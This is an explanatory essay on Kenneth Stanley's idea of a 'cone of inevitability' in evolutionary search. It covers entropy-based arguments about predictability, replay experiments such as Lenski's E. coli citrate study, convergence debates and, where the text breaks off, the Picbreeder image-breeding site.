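# The cone of inevitability: why distant outcomes of an evolutionary search are hard to predict

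## What the cone of inevitability claims

An evolutionary search is any process that repeatedly makes varied copies of something and keeps some of them. The oldest example is life on Earth, in which organisms reproduce with small genetic differences and some of the offspring live to reproduce. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have written programs that do the same with lists of numbers, neural networks and pieces of code. The "cone of inevitability" is an image of how the possible outcomes of such a search spread out as one looks further ahead. An informed observer can say roughly what comes next near the starting point, where the cone is narrow, but can say much less about outcomes further out, where it is wide.

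The phrase is associated with Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher who has been a professor and has worked at Uber and OpenAI. He was Senior Vice President of Open-endedness at Lila Sciences when Samuel Arbesman interviewed him for Lux Capital's *the future of science in an age of spending cuts*. Stanley has studied open-endedness for many years. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without settling on a final result. *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tries to make this exact by defining open-endedness through novelty and learnability. Natural evolution is the standard example, and human invention is another. Computer programs have been much less successful at it, and *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) presented the problem as a neglected grand challenge for computer science.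 Stanley told the podcast Brain Inspired, in *BI 086 Ken Stanley* (2020), that very few machine-learning algorithms were worth running for more than a week or a month, because most reach a solution or get stuck and then produce nothing further.

### Where the phrase comes from

No traceable text by Stanley defines the cone of inevitability, and searches for the exact phrase have found no page that uses it. He may well have used it in a talk or conversation that left no searchable record. Its meaning therefore has to be inferred from the words themselves and from his recorded views.

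The closest match is a passage in the Brain Inspired interview where Stanley talks about his one-year-old child. A baby shakes an arm, hits something by accident, and discovers that it can hit things. Then it learns to push things around, and later to hold them. Stanley sees no plan in this. Each discovery is a stepping stone, meaning an earlier result that brings a later one within reach. Yet babies generally end up holding things and walking. Stanley called this an "interesting notion of inevitability and open endedness", in which the early stages of an open-ended process can be quite predictable even though the later stages are not. Nobody who saw the podcast's host as an infant could have predicted that he would run an interview show. The word "cone" does not occur in the interview, but it suggests the same pattern of a near-certain beginning that opens onto an unforeseeable future.

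### Two readings of the image

The phrase "cone of inevitability" can be read with the stress on "inevitability", meaning that some outcomes must come sooner or later and all of them fall within a certain range. It can also be read with the stress on "cone", meaning that the range widens with distance. Stanley has said things that fit each reading.

The best evidence for inevitability is Stanley's remark to Brain Inspired that in evolution "anything that can be, will be". He compared evolution to milk spilling across a table, which given enough time covers everything except where a wall blocks it. The walls represent constraints, which in his usage are conditions that every candidate must meet to stay in the search. For living things, the condition is to survive and reproduce. Stanley distinguishes a constraint from an objective, which is a target that the search has not yet reached and uses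 to score candidates. The first organism could already reproduce, so reproduction was never a target for evolution. The requirement to reproduce only rules out lineages that fail to do so.

The milk picture cannot be literally true. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins that are 100 links long. No planet has enough time or material to try more than a tiny fraction of them. The claim is more plausible if "anything" means broad kinds of outcome, such as flight or vision, each of which a great many different genetic sequences could produce.

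Stanley also supported the widening-range reading in the same interview, saying that nothing in the ingredients of early evolution pointed towards a brain. "You can't extrapolate that far out," he said. Five years later, in *What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?*, he told Jim O'Shaughnessy that a far-off objective lies "in a fog" because nobody knows which stepping stones lead to it. His wider argument that distant inventions cannot be foreseen builds on this. He combined both readings in that conversation when he said that if people organise a search well, "something interesting will happen. I just can't say what it is".

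Both can be true, because an outcome can be nearly certain for a whole search and very unlikely for any one lineage in it. Suppose that 500 lineages evolve independently and each has a 1% chance of developing some feature. The chance that at least one of them develops it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, but a prediction that a particular lineage will develop it has only a 1% chance of being right.

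Other fields also use cones, and their meanings are easily confused with this one's. The best known is the forecaster's "cone of uncertainty". Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty* gives two examples, the maps that show where a hurricane may go and the branching trees of prices that analysts use to value financial options. Both start from the present and widen towards the future. They show how much a forecaster knows and do not imply that anything inside the cone must happen. People who study the future professionally also have a "futures cone", which Voros (2017) recalls adapting in 2000 for his work as a foresight analyst.

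Two other cones come from the study of evolution. Wolfram, in *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, draws a network in which each link is a single mutation. A fitness function, which is a rule for scoring candidates, gives a direction to each link that changes the score. Wolfram calls the part of the network that can then be reached from a given start an "evolution cone". It shows where a search can go, but not how likely it is to get there. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised an older picture, the "cone of increasing diversity", in which life begins with a few forms and branches into ever more. According to the encyclopedia article *Contingency (evolutionary biology)*, Gould thought that early life may have had more basic body plans than exist now, and that extinction then removed many of them. The picture he criticised concerns how much variety exists at a given time, which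 is separate from predictability, since variety could increase in a way that everyone foresaw.

### Three questions about predictability

The widening reading is often put as "evolution becomes less predictable as it proceeds". This runs together three questions, which can have different answers for the same search:

- Stand at the start and consider later and later endpoints. Does uncertainty about them grow?
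- Choose one endpoint, say generation 1,000, and watch the search approach it. Does uncertainty about that endpoint shrink?
- Always look the same distance ahead, say ten generations. Is an old run harder to predict than a young one?

Answering them takes a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is entropy. If an outcome X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), then its entropy is

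H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the possible values. In words, entropy is the average surprise that the outcome will bring, counted in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3. The expression H(E | A) stands for the uncertainty about an endpoint E that remains, on average, for someone who has learned A.

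In a very simple example, a search comes to a fork at every step and takes the likelier of two branches with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. Each fork has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, roughly half that of a fair coin toss. The branches never merge, so every sequence of turns ends in a different place.

Later endpoints of this search are harder to predict from the start. The best forecast is the path that takes the more likely branch at every fork. It has a 90% chance of being right at each fork, but its chance of reaching the correct endpoint is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, after 10 steps and only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, after 50. Entropy rises from 4.7 bits to 23.4 bits between those two points.

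The endpoint becomes easier to predict as the search gets closer to it. After 40 of the 50 steps, only ten forks remain, uncertainty about the endpoint is down to 4.7 bits, and the best guess is again right with probability 0.35. A prediction ten steps ahead has 4.7 bits of uncertainty whether the search has just begun or has already run for a million steps.

So in this one search uncertainty grows, shrinks or stays the same, depending on the question. Only the shrinking holds for every process.

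### Why watching helps

Let A be the steps that an observer has seen so far, B the next step, and E the fixed endpoint. Then

H(E | A, B) ≤ H(E | A)

for any process whatever. The reason is that the forecast an observer holds before seeing B is a weighted average of the forecasts that the observer might hold afterwards, with each weighted by how likely it is. Averaging several forecasts blurs them together. Because −p log₂ p is a concave function (its graph bends downwards), the entropy of the blurred forecast can never be lower than the average entropy of the forecasts that went into it.

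The inequality is about average uncertainty, so a particular observation can still leave an observer more uncertain than before. Suppose a search takes a common branch with probability 0.9, which leads to a single endpoint, and otherwise takes a rare branch, which leads to eight others, all equally likely. Before the fork, uncertainty about the endpoint is 0.77 bits. It drops to 0 if the search takes the common branch and rises to 3 bits if it takes the rare one. The average after the fork is 0.3 bits, which is lower than before, as the inequality requires.

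### When later endpoints are harder to predict

A general result about memoryless processes applies to the view from the start. A process is memoryless if its next state depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. An evolving population is nearly memoryless if the description of its present state covers everything that affects the next generation, including the population's surroundings.

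Call the starting state S, a later state M, and a still later state E. The information that S carries about E is the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about E, or I(S; E) = H(E) − H(E | S). One can add up the information that S carries about M and E together in either order:

I(S; M) + I(S; E | M) = I(S; E) + I(S; M | E)

In a memoryless process, someone who already knows M learns nothing more about E from S, so the second term on the left is zero. Since the last term on the right cannot be negative, I(S; E) ≤ I(S; M). This means the start never carries more information about a later state than about an earlier one.

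Information about the start can fade while the endpoint becomes easier to predict, so this argument doesn't prove that the cone always widens. This happens whenever a search climbs towards a single peak. For example, suppose a search has ten useful mutations to collect, picks up one per step in random order, and never loses any. After one step it is in one of 10 equally likely states, which is 3.3 bits of entropy. After five steps there are 252 possible combinations and 8.0 bits. After ten steps it has all ten mutations, so only one state is possible and entropy is back to 0. The range of outcomes widens and then narrows, more like a spindle than a cone. The mutations could arrive in over 3.6 million orders, so the route is practically impossible to guess even though the destination is certain.

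The result about memoryless processes still applies here. If many such searches start from different states and all climb the same peak, knowing the starting state eventually doesn't help predict the endpoint, because the endpoint is already known. This complicates the idea of a forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a prediction still beats a naive guess. Once the searches are close to the peak, no prediction from the starting state beats the naive guess that they will be at the peak, because that guess is already right.

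A search widens if its forks never merge. It also widens if it has no preferred direction, so that every change is exactly as likely as its reverse. From a known start, the entropy of such a search never falls from one step to the next, but the number of possible outcomes limits how high it can go. Ten sites with two possible states each have 1,024 combinations, so the entropy can never exceed 10 bits, however long the search runs. A cone can keep widening forever only if the number of possible outcomes is unlimited.

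### Whether old runs are harder to predict

Stanley's example of the baby can be read in two ways. The first is that an adult's job is hard to predict at birth because it is far in the future. But Stanley also says that the early stages of an open-ended process are the predictable ones, which could mean that ten years of adult life are harder to predict than the first ten years of life. On this second reading, prediction gets harder as the process ages, even when looking the same distance ahead.

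Old runs can become harder to predict only if the process itself changes as it ages. If its statistical rules stay the same, an observer who has seen more of it can predict ten steps ahead at least as well, on average, as one who has seen less. The ten-mutation climb does change as it ages, but fewer and fewer mutations remain to choose from, so it becomes easier to predict, which is the opposite of what Stanley's claim requires.

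He has described a mechanism that would have the opposite effect. In the Brain Inspired interview he said that organisms are both solutions and opportunities. A tree is a way of making a living, but it also makes giraffes possible, and giraffes provide a living for whatever eats them. If each new thing adds to the number of things that could come next, the next step can become harder to predict. A toy version starts with two equally likely options and gains one more at every step, again with branches that never merge. The table compares it with the other two searches.

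| Search | Later endpoints, seen from the start | One endpoint, as steps come in | One step ahead, as the run ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forks taken with probability 0.9 | Grows: 4.7 bits at step 10, 23.4 at step 50 | Shrinks | Stays at 0.47 bits |
| Ten mutations, single peak | Rises to 8.0 bits at step 5, back to 0 at step 10 | Shrinks until step 10, which was certain all along | Falls from 3.3 bits to 0 |
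| One new option per step | Grows: 25.3 bits at step 10 | Shrinks | Grows: 1 bit at step 1, 4 bits at step 15 |

However, more options do not guarantee more uncertainty. If nearly all the probability stays on one or two of them, a long list of unlikely ones adds very little entropy. Only data can settle whether real searches behave like the last row.

### How finely to describe an outcome

All of these figures depend on the level of description, which is how finely one specifies an outcome. "Has eyes" is a coarse description of an animal, and its exact gene sequence is a very fine one.

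The forks show how large the effect can be. So far the outcome has been the exact path, and there are about 10¹⁵ possible paths after 50 steps. Suppose instead that the outcome is the number of times the search took the likelier branch. This number averages 45 and lies between 41 and 49 with a probability of about 0.97. Its entropy is 3.1 bits, against 23.4 for the path. The search is unchanged, and its likeliest path still comes up only once in about 200 runs.

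The difference comes from adding up many unlikely paths. Any particular path with 45 more likely branches and 5 less likely ones is 59,049 times less probable than the path that takes the more likely branch every time. But there are more than two million such paths, and their total probability is about 0.18. An observer who records only the number of less likely branches doesn't need to identify which path occurred. The trees that analysts use to value options work on the same principle in their usual form, because a rise followed by a fall leads to the same price as a fall followed by a rise.

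Uncertainty about the number of steps that took the likelier branch still grows with distance, but slowly, from 1.8 bits after 10 steps to 3.1 after 50. The cone narrows for the share of steps that did so, which typically differs from 90% by about 9 percentage points after 10 steps, 4 after 50, and less than 1 after 1,000.

In evolutionary biology, contingency means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, and convergence means that separate lineages or runs reach similar outcomes. If two runs of the forking search each take the likelier branch 45 times but end in different places, they are an example of contingency when we compare their paths and of convergence when we compare how many likelier branches they took. Biologists who disagree about whether evolution is predictable may sometimes be describing the same events at different levels.

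Coarse outcomes are not always predictable. The total is easy to forecast because it depends on many separate forks, none of which matters much. If the first fork alone decided whether a lineage could ever evolve eyes, "has eyes" would still be a coarse description, but averaging over the later forks would not help to predict it. A forecast can also be too coarse. "Something interesting will happen" is safe partly because it excludes so little.

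Entropy is a limited measure for open-ended searches because calculating it requires a full list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit* (2011) distinguishes "closed" models of evolution, in which every possible genotype belongs to a set that the modeller fixed in advance, from "open-ended" ones, in which evolution produces new genotypes outside any such set. The examples of the forks and the ten mutations are closed in this sense. In an open-ended search, a forecaster can add an entry for "anything else" so that the probabilities sum to one. But that entry groups all real novelties together, and for a distant endpoint it may need to include most of the probability.

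## Would evolution repeat itself? Replay experiments since 1989

Nobody can list every outcome of an open-ended search, but researchers can study how predictable it is by restarting evolution from the same state, or from a stored earlier one, and seeing whether the same things happen. This is called a replay experiment. Gould's book *Wonderful Life* (1989) made the idea famous as a thought experiment, and biologists have since run many small versions, mostly with microbes.

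### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

*Wonderful Life* is about the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies. Its animals lived more than 500 million years ago in the Cambrian, not long after most of the main animal groups appeared. Many of them looked like nothing alive today, and only a few of their lineages lasted. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate (the group that includes all vertebrates) and possibly an ancestor of humans. Gould asked why *Pikaia* survived when *Opabinia*, *Wiwaxia* and others did not. He thought the extinction was more like a lottery among animals that were equally well adapted in different ways. If the survivors had instead been much better adapted than the rest, the same animals would survive every time evolution was replayed.

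Gould proposed a thought experiment in which we rewind life's tape to any time and place in the past and "let the tape run again", a passage the philosopher John Beatty quotes in *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*. Gould expected a replay to follow a path "radically different from the road actually taken". *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes another passage, in which he doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again. He also believed that nobody could ever do the experiment.

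The best-known reply came from Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at the University of Cambridge who had once made a point much like Gould's about the same fossils. In 1985 he remarked that if "the clock was turned back", relatives of *Wiwaxia* might have succeeded instead of molluscs. Gould quoted the remark in his book, and Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) reprints it. Conway Morris later took the opposite side, most fully in *Life's Solution* (2003). He based his case on convergence, the repeated appearance of similar features in very different lineages. The Templeton Ideas Podcast (2026) gives vision, wings and intelligence as his examples. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* summarises this view as holding that a replay would end in more or less the same place, with history changing only minor details.

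Conway Morris extended the argument to microbes in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010). Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, separately evolved a flagellar motor, which drives the whip-like tail some cells swim with. Microbes in both groups also adapted separately to very salty and very hot places.

Examples like these show that convergence happens, but measuring how often it happens would also require counting the lineages that met the same challenge and responded differently. Blount and colleagues say that this frequency is difficult to quantify, and they describe a case that could be counted as convergence or not. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both feed by finding grubs in dead wood, digging through to them and pulling them out. The two animals converged on this way of life but evolved different anatomy for it, because primates have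 no beaks and birds have no fingers.

### Two senses of contingency

Gould never formally defined contingency, and Beatty (2006) showed that he used the word in two senses. One is unpredictability, where evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point. The other is causal dependence, where the outcome depends on the starting point. Beatty's example of an outcome with neither property is a marble at the bottom of a bowl, because the marble would end up there from any starting point inside the rim.

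Whales illustrate causal dependence. Like fish, they have no legs, which makes sense in water. But they descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a pelvis that natural selection has not removed. Gould attributed such traces to "historical constraints", features of an ancestor that limit the variations on which selection can later act.

The entropy formulas from the previous section can express both senses. Suppose that replays begin from several different starting states S and lead to outcomes E. Then

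H(E) = H(E | S) + I(S; E)

Here H(E | S) measures unpredictability, and I(S; E), the information that the start carries about the outcome, measures dependence on the start. (It measures causal dependence only if the experimenter sets the starting states. Otherwise something else, such as a difference in environment, could produce the same correlation.)

For example, suppose there are two equally common ancestors and two possible outcomes. If one ancestor always leads to the first outcome and the other always leads to the second, H(E) is 1 bit, all from dependence. If each ancestor leads to either outcome with equal probability, H(E) is also 1 bit, all from unpredictability. For the marble, both are zero. In these terms, Gould held that dependence and unpredictability are both large, while Conway Morris held that their total is small for any outcome that matters much.

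Gould was also unclear about where a replay should begin. In some passages he wrote of an "identical starting point", and in others he proposed to alter an early event slightly and see what followed. Beatty argues for the identical start. Gould's main example begins with all the Burgess animals alive and reruns the extinction to see whether *Pikaia* survives. Removing *Pikaia* at the start would assume the accident whose likelihood was in question. Blount and colleagues think several of Gould's remarks suggest slightly altered starts instead. The choice affects what counts as a test of his view. Replays from identical starts can reveal only unpredictability, so experimenters must vary the start to measure how much the outcome depends on it.

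### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from a single ancestor and kept in identical conditions. The bacteria live in a liquid whose main food is a limited supply of glucose. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold. This takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6), or about 6.6 generations a day. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which gives them a record of earlier generations that they can revive.

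Evolving twelve initially identical populations under identical conditions amounts to replaying evolution twelve times. Blount and colleagues describe how similar the populations were after more than 65,000 generations.

| Outcome | Populations that share it |
|---|---|
| Higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells than the ancestor | All twelve |
| Very similar fitness in the experiment's own conditions | Most, though small differences persist |
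| Helpful mutations in the same genes | Some or all, depending on the gene |
| Exactly the same change to the DNA | Rarely more than one |
| A much higher mutation rate | Six |
| Two or more lineages that coexist stably | Many |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | One |

In the first four rows, as expected, coarse outcomes repeated more often than fine ones. All the populations improved, often through changes in the same genes, but almost never through the same mutation. The last row is an exception. It is as coarse as the first, recording only whether the bacteria can live on a certain food, yet only one of the twelve populations can. Fitness can also be hard to predict, since populations with nearly equal fitness on the experiment's glucose differ considerably on other foods.

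Other experiments have produced similar results. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses and multicellular organisms. They found that replicate populations usually change in the same general direction, and that the populations differ least in fitness, more in physical traits and most in genes. There are exceptions. When Collins and Bell grew five identical populations of algae in air with extra carbon dioxide, the populations adapted in two starkly different ways. Blount and colleagues chose the studies for variety and did not attempt a formal meta-analysis, so their survey gives no reliable estimate of how common each outcome is.

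### Replaying the citrate mutation

The liquid in Lenski's experiment has always contained citrate, though not as food for the bacteria. Citrate would be a rich source of food, but *E. coli* normally can't grow on it when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. A few wild strains can grow on citrate because they acquired DNA from other bacteria, but Lenski's populations had no other bacteria to get such DNA from.

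No population used citrate for about 31,000 generations, until one began to. National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports that citrate users made up 0.5% of that population at generation 31,500 and 19% within another 1,000 generations. The new food eventually let the population grow several times larger.

Growth on citrate might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Replays should then produce citrate users about equally often, and perhaps almost never, whatever generation they start from. Alternatively, it might need several mutations, the last of which is useless unless the population already has the others. In that case, citrate users should evolve mostly in replays that start late, after the earlier mutations have occurred.

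In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) revived frozen cells from 16 points in the history of the citrate population and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations.

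The first of those counts puts a rough upper limit on the probability that a cell becomes a citrate user. If each cell has the same small probability p of doing so, the chance of seeing no citrate users among n cells is about e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. That chance falls below 5% once np is greater than 3. With 8.4 trillion cells, a probability above about 4 in 10 trillion per cell would therefore have given a more than 95% chance of at least one citrate user.

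The experimenters concluded that by generation 20,000 the population had acquired at least one "potentiating" mutation, which made citrate use easier to evolve later. The food, temperature and daily routine had stayed the same, but the bacteria's genes had changed, and this changed the odds of evolving citrate use. That outcome was still far from certain, because the original population took about another 11,000 generations to reach it.

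This is an unusually clear case of contingency in both senses. The twelve populations began alike but ended differently, and when a single population was replayed, its chance of evolving citrate use depended on the generation the replay started from. It is also a real example of how watching a search can leave an observer less certain. If, for illustration, this population's chance of using citrate by some fixed date was 1 in 1,000 at the start and 1 in 10 once the potentiating mutation had spread, uncertainty about the outcome would rise from 0.01 bits to 0.47. An observer at the start could have confidently but wrongly predicted that the population would not evolve citrate use.

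The experiment doesn't show how common such turning points are. The researchers chose to replay this population because something remarkable had already happened in it, and only five of the 51 studies in the 2018 survey included replays from stored ancestors.

### How early changes alter later odds

Contingency of this kind depends on epistasis, in which a mutation's effect varies with the mutations already present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that if every mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever came before it, earlier changes would not meaningfully affect later ones.

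The citrate mutation shows how far such effects can go. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, asked why citrate use took so long to appear and why it appeared only once. According to Blount and colleagues' review of this work, citrate use was slightly helpful in the ancestor. But in the early years, mutations that improved growth on glucose helped so much more that any rare citrate user would have lost the competition. Those mutations also changed the cells so that citrate use became harmful. More mutations followed between generations 10,000 and 29,000, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria live on acetate, a waste product of glucose. After that, citrate use was slightly helpful again. By then, large improvements on glucose had stopped sweeping through the population, so the weak early citrate users survived long enough to pick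 up further mutations that made citrate use very helpful.

The odds of evolving citrate use therefore didn't rise steadily as the population came nearer to it. They depended partly on genes and partly on how strong the competition was, and for a time the bacteria adapted in a way that made citrate use less likely. An observer who judged the mutation by its value at any one moment would have had little idea of what it could later become.

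Woods and colleagues revived four closely related clones from early in the history of another of Lenski's populations. The clones came from two competing lineages, and the one that eventually died out was fitter at that stage. In replays, the lineage that had survived tended to win again because it was more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. Blount and colleagues report that this difference came from a strong interaction between mutations at two places in the genome. The outcome was fairly repeatable, but a prediction based on early fitness would have been wrong.

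An outcome can depend heavily on history and still be predictable. Dependence on an earlier event makes an outcome hard to predict only when that event could easily have gone another way. Suppose that mutation B helps only cells that already have mutation A. B is then contingent on A in the sense of causal dependence, but if A is so useful that it spreads in every replay, B can follow in every replay too. This is why *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) can consistently report both "extreme parallelism" and frequent historical contingency in the same bacteria, since it defines contingency as dependence on earlier helpful mutations.

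### Separating chance from history

To measure how much a different past would matter, which twelve identical populations can't show, experimenters first let populations diverge and then put them all in a new environment. Travisano and colleagues were the first to use this design to measure the effect of history explicitly. According to Blount and colleagues, Travisano's group took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, started three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose, another sugar.

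The grouping lets experimenters separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history. The average change across all 36 populations reflects adaptation to maltose. Differences among the three populations from one clone can only be due to chance, since they had the same ancestor and the same conditions. Any difference between groups from different clones beyond what chance can explain is the effect of history. Chance and history correspond to H(E | S) and I(S; E), though experimenters usually measure them as variances.

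The clones had never adapted to maltose, and at first their fitness on it varied widely because of their different histories. After 1,000 generations, adaptation had removed most of this variation, and the populations had reached similar fitness whatever their starting point. Later experiments have often found the same for fitness, although traces of history tend to remain in the genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, a 2013 virus study, reports the same pattern.

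However, 2,000 generations on glucose is a short history. Blount and colleagues find that adaptation makes populations converge less the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed. For instance, strains of *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to the laboratory at different rates, and their initial fitness there did not explain the difference. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) likewise found that how the bacteria adapt to heat depends on their genetic background. These results make it hard to extrapolate directly from the laboratory to the history of life, whose main branches have been separate for hundreds of millions of years.

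### A curve that predicts fitness

The strongest evidence for predictability in Lenski's experiment concerns average fitness, which researchers measure by letting evolved bacteria compete against the ancestor. The populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tried two formulas for this slowdown. One was a curve that levels off at a maximum. The other was a power law, in which fitness after t generations is

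w(t) = (bt + 1)ᵃ

where a and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. The ancestor has a fitness of 1. A power law of this kind slows down but never reaches a ceiling. Once bt is much larger than 1, each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies fitness by the same factor, 2ᵃ. If a were 0.1, for example, fitness would rise by about 7% between generations 10,000 and 20,000, and by another 7% between 20,000 and 40,000.

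The researchers then fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone and extended them to generation 50,000. A chart on The LTEE, the experiment's website, compares these forecasts with the measurements. The power law, a formula with two constants, came close to the measured average fitness even 30,000 generations ahead, whereas the curve with a maximum predicted too little improvement. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) later reported in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* that fitness was still rising and that its path differed between populations.

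A forecaster at generation 20,000 could therefore have predicted from the fitness curve roughly how fit the bacteria would be much later. The curve would not have helped them predict that one population was about to start living on citrate, a new food, even though that population already had a potentiating mutation. Average fitness depends on many small events, as the count of likelier branches did in the forking search, while citrate use depended on a few particular mutations in a single population.

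The curve is also little help in explaining why improvement slows. The website describes a model that produces a power law from two causes, competition between different helpful mutations and a form of epistasis in which each mutation helps less as fitness rises. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve is barely enough to distinguish this sort of model from others, including some with no direct epistasis. Fitness can be forecast without knowing which model is right, but the amount of contingency depends on the answer, because without epistasis there would be hardly any. Good forecasts of fitness are therefore not evidence against contingency.

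Digital evolution can help test whether the pattern is peculiar to bacteria. In the software Avida, the organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Experimenters control every condition and can reconstruct every lineage perfectly. Wiser (2015) found that fitness in Avida followed the same kind of power law, in both the simplest and the most complex environments he tried. He suggested that such curves may be a general feature of evolving systems. The match is striking because Avida and *E. coli* share no biochemistry, but two systems are a small basis for generalising. The match also concerns only fitness, so it doesn't show that separate runs of Avida arrive at similar programs.

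### Eyes, minds and culture

Laboratory replays last decades at most, so they can't settle whether eyes or intelligence would evolve again. The evidence on that question comes from lineages that separated long ago. The philosopher Rachell Powell, interviewed by the physicist Sean Carroll in *Rachell Powell on Evolutionary Convergence, Morality, and Mind* (2026), thinks the question is still open and that biologists have gone wrong by treating convergence as a single phenomenon that either refutes Gould or doesn't. The reason a feature recurs matters. If two close relatives evolve the same feature, for example, genes inherited from their common ancestor may have made that outcome more likely.

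Powell also warns against the "bundling fallacy", her term for treating an animal's features as a package. Science fiction often does this by giving intelligent aliens two arms and two legs, or more recently the body of an octopus. But the same animal can have one feature that evolves repeatedly and another that never will, so each needs its own evidence. She considers body plans mostly contingent, and explains Gould's reasons in terms of embryos. Once later steps in an embryo's growth depend on early ones, a change to an early step disrupts the whole system, so the basic plan becomes fixed. If different plans had become fixed in the Cambrian, today's animals would have different shapes.

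Her view of minds is closer to Conway Morris's. She told Carroll there is strong evidence that brains evolved independently in arthropods (the group that includes insects), vertebrates, and cephalopods such as the octopus. In all three groups, brains evolved together with good vision and an active body. She points to experiments in which bees learn the abstract ideas of "same" and "different" using shapes, then apply them to smells.

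These repeated origins matter because human intelligence alone is poor evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve. Only an intelligent species can ask that question, so humans would find themselves intelligent even if intelligence were extraordinarily rare. But they could have asked it even if no clever bees or octopuses had evolved, so those animals do count as evidence. They are weaker evidence than intelligent life on three separate planets would be, because humans, bees and octopuses share a distant ancestor and therefore some of their genes.

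How much convergence Powell finds depends on how she defines the features. She defines them by what they do, not how they work. If an eye were defined by the exact structure of the human one, she points out, an octopus would not have eyes and could not see. She likewise defines social norms as rules that members of a group enforce on one another to keep up a high level of cooperation. By that definition some ants have norms and chimpanzees mostly don't, because in chimpanzee groups mainly the dominant animals control the others. The definition is not empty, since it excludes our closest relatives, though a critic could say it is still so broad that convergence is almost guaranteed. It supports the prediction that highly cooperative societies will tend to have some means of enforcement, but no prediction about whether their members will understand the rules.

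Taken with the laboratory results, this suggests that an outcome tends to recur when there are many ways to reach it and each step towards it is already useful. Higher fitness in a steady environment meets both conditions, and vision probably does too. An outcome is hard to predict, even in broad terms, if every route to it passes through the same unlikely step, as seems to be true of growth on citrate.

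Powell believes that cumulative culture, the ability to keep inventions and improve on them over generations, is another such case. Humans had modern bodies, language and close cooperation for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years before their culture began to build up this way. For about 99% of their history, she says, they had no more effect on their surroundings than other social predators, and their numbers were so small that they could easily have died out. She thinks dozens of separate adaptations, many of which had evolved for unrelated reasons, had to come together before culture could build up this way. Hands, for example, became free because walking upright was efficient, millions of years before anyone used them for fine work.

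The long delay fits her explanation, but it would also fit a slow process that was bound to succeed. Lenski's group faced the same ambiguity when a single population began to use citrate after 31,000 generations. They resolved it by rerunning evolution from frozen samples of earlier generations, which is impossible with early humans.

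## Stanley's case that distant inventions cannot be foreseen, from 2007 onward

Stanley has argued from computer searches that are small enough to record in full, because nobody can rerun human history to see whether people would invent the computer again. He found that the early steps towards a result in these searches often look nothing like it, and concluded that people can't recognise the first steps towards a distant invention either.

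### An alien that became a car

The argument began with Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures that Stanley and his students at the University of Central Florida opened to the public on August 1, 2007. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain how it worked in *Picbreeder*. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The program then replaced all 15 with offspring, which were copies with small random changes, or mixtures if there was more than one parent. The visitor repeated this until an image seemed worth publishing. Other visitors could "branch" a published image by breeding from a copy of it, while the original stayed on the site.

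A small network of mathematical functions generates each Picbreeder image. For each point, the network takes the coordinates x and y and the distance from the centre, passes them through functions such as sine waves and bell curves, and returns a colour. Sine waves produce repetition, and bell curves produce symmetry. A mutation can change how strongly one function feeds into another, or add a new function or connection, so images can become more complex over generations.

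By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published images, including faces, fish and landscapes. Random networks of similar complexity produce nothing recognisable, so these pictures depended heavily on the visitors' choices. They also depended heavily on branching, since the average image took about 20 generations to breed in its own session but about 151 counting its ancestors' sessions. The site had no overall target, although some visitors had their own.

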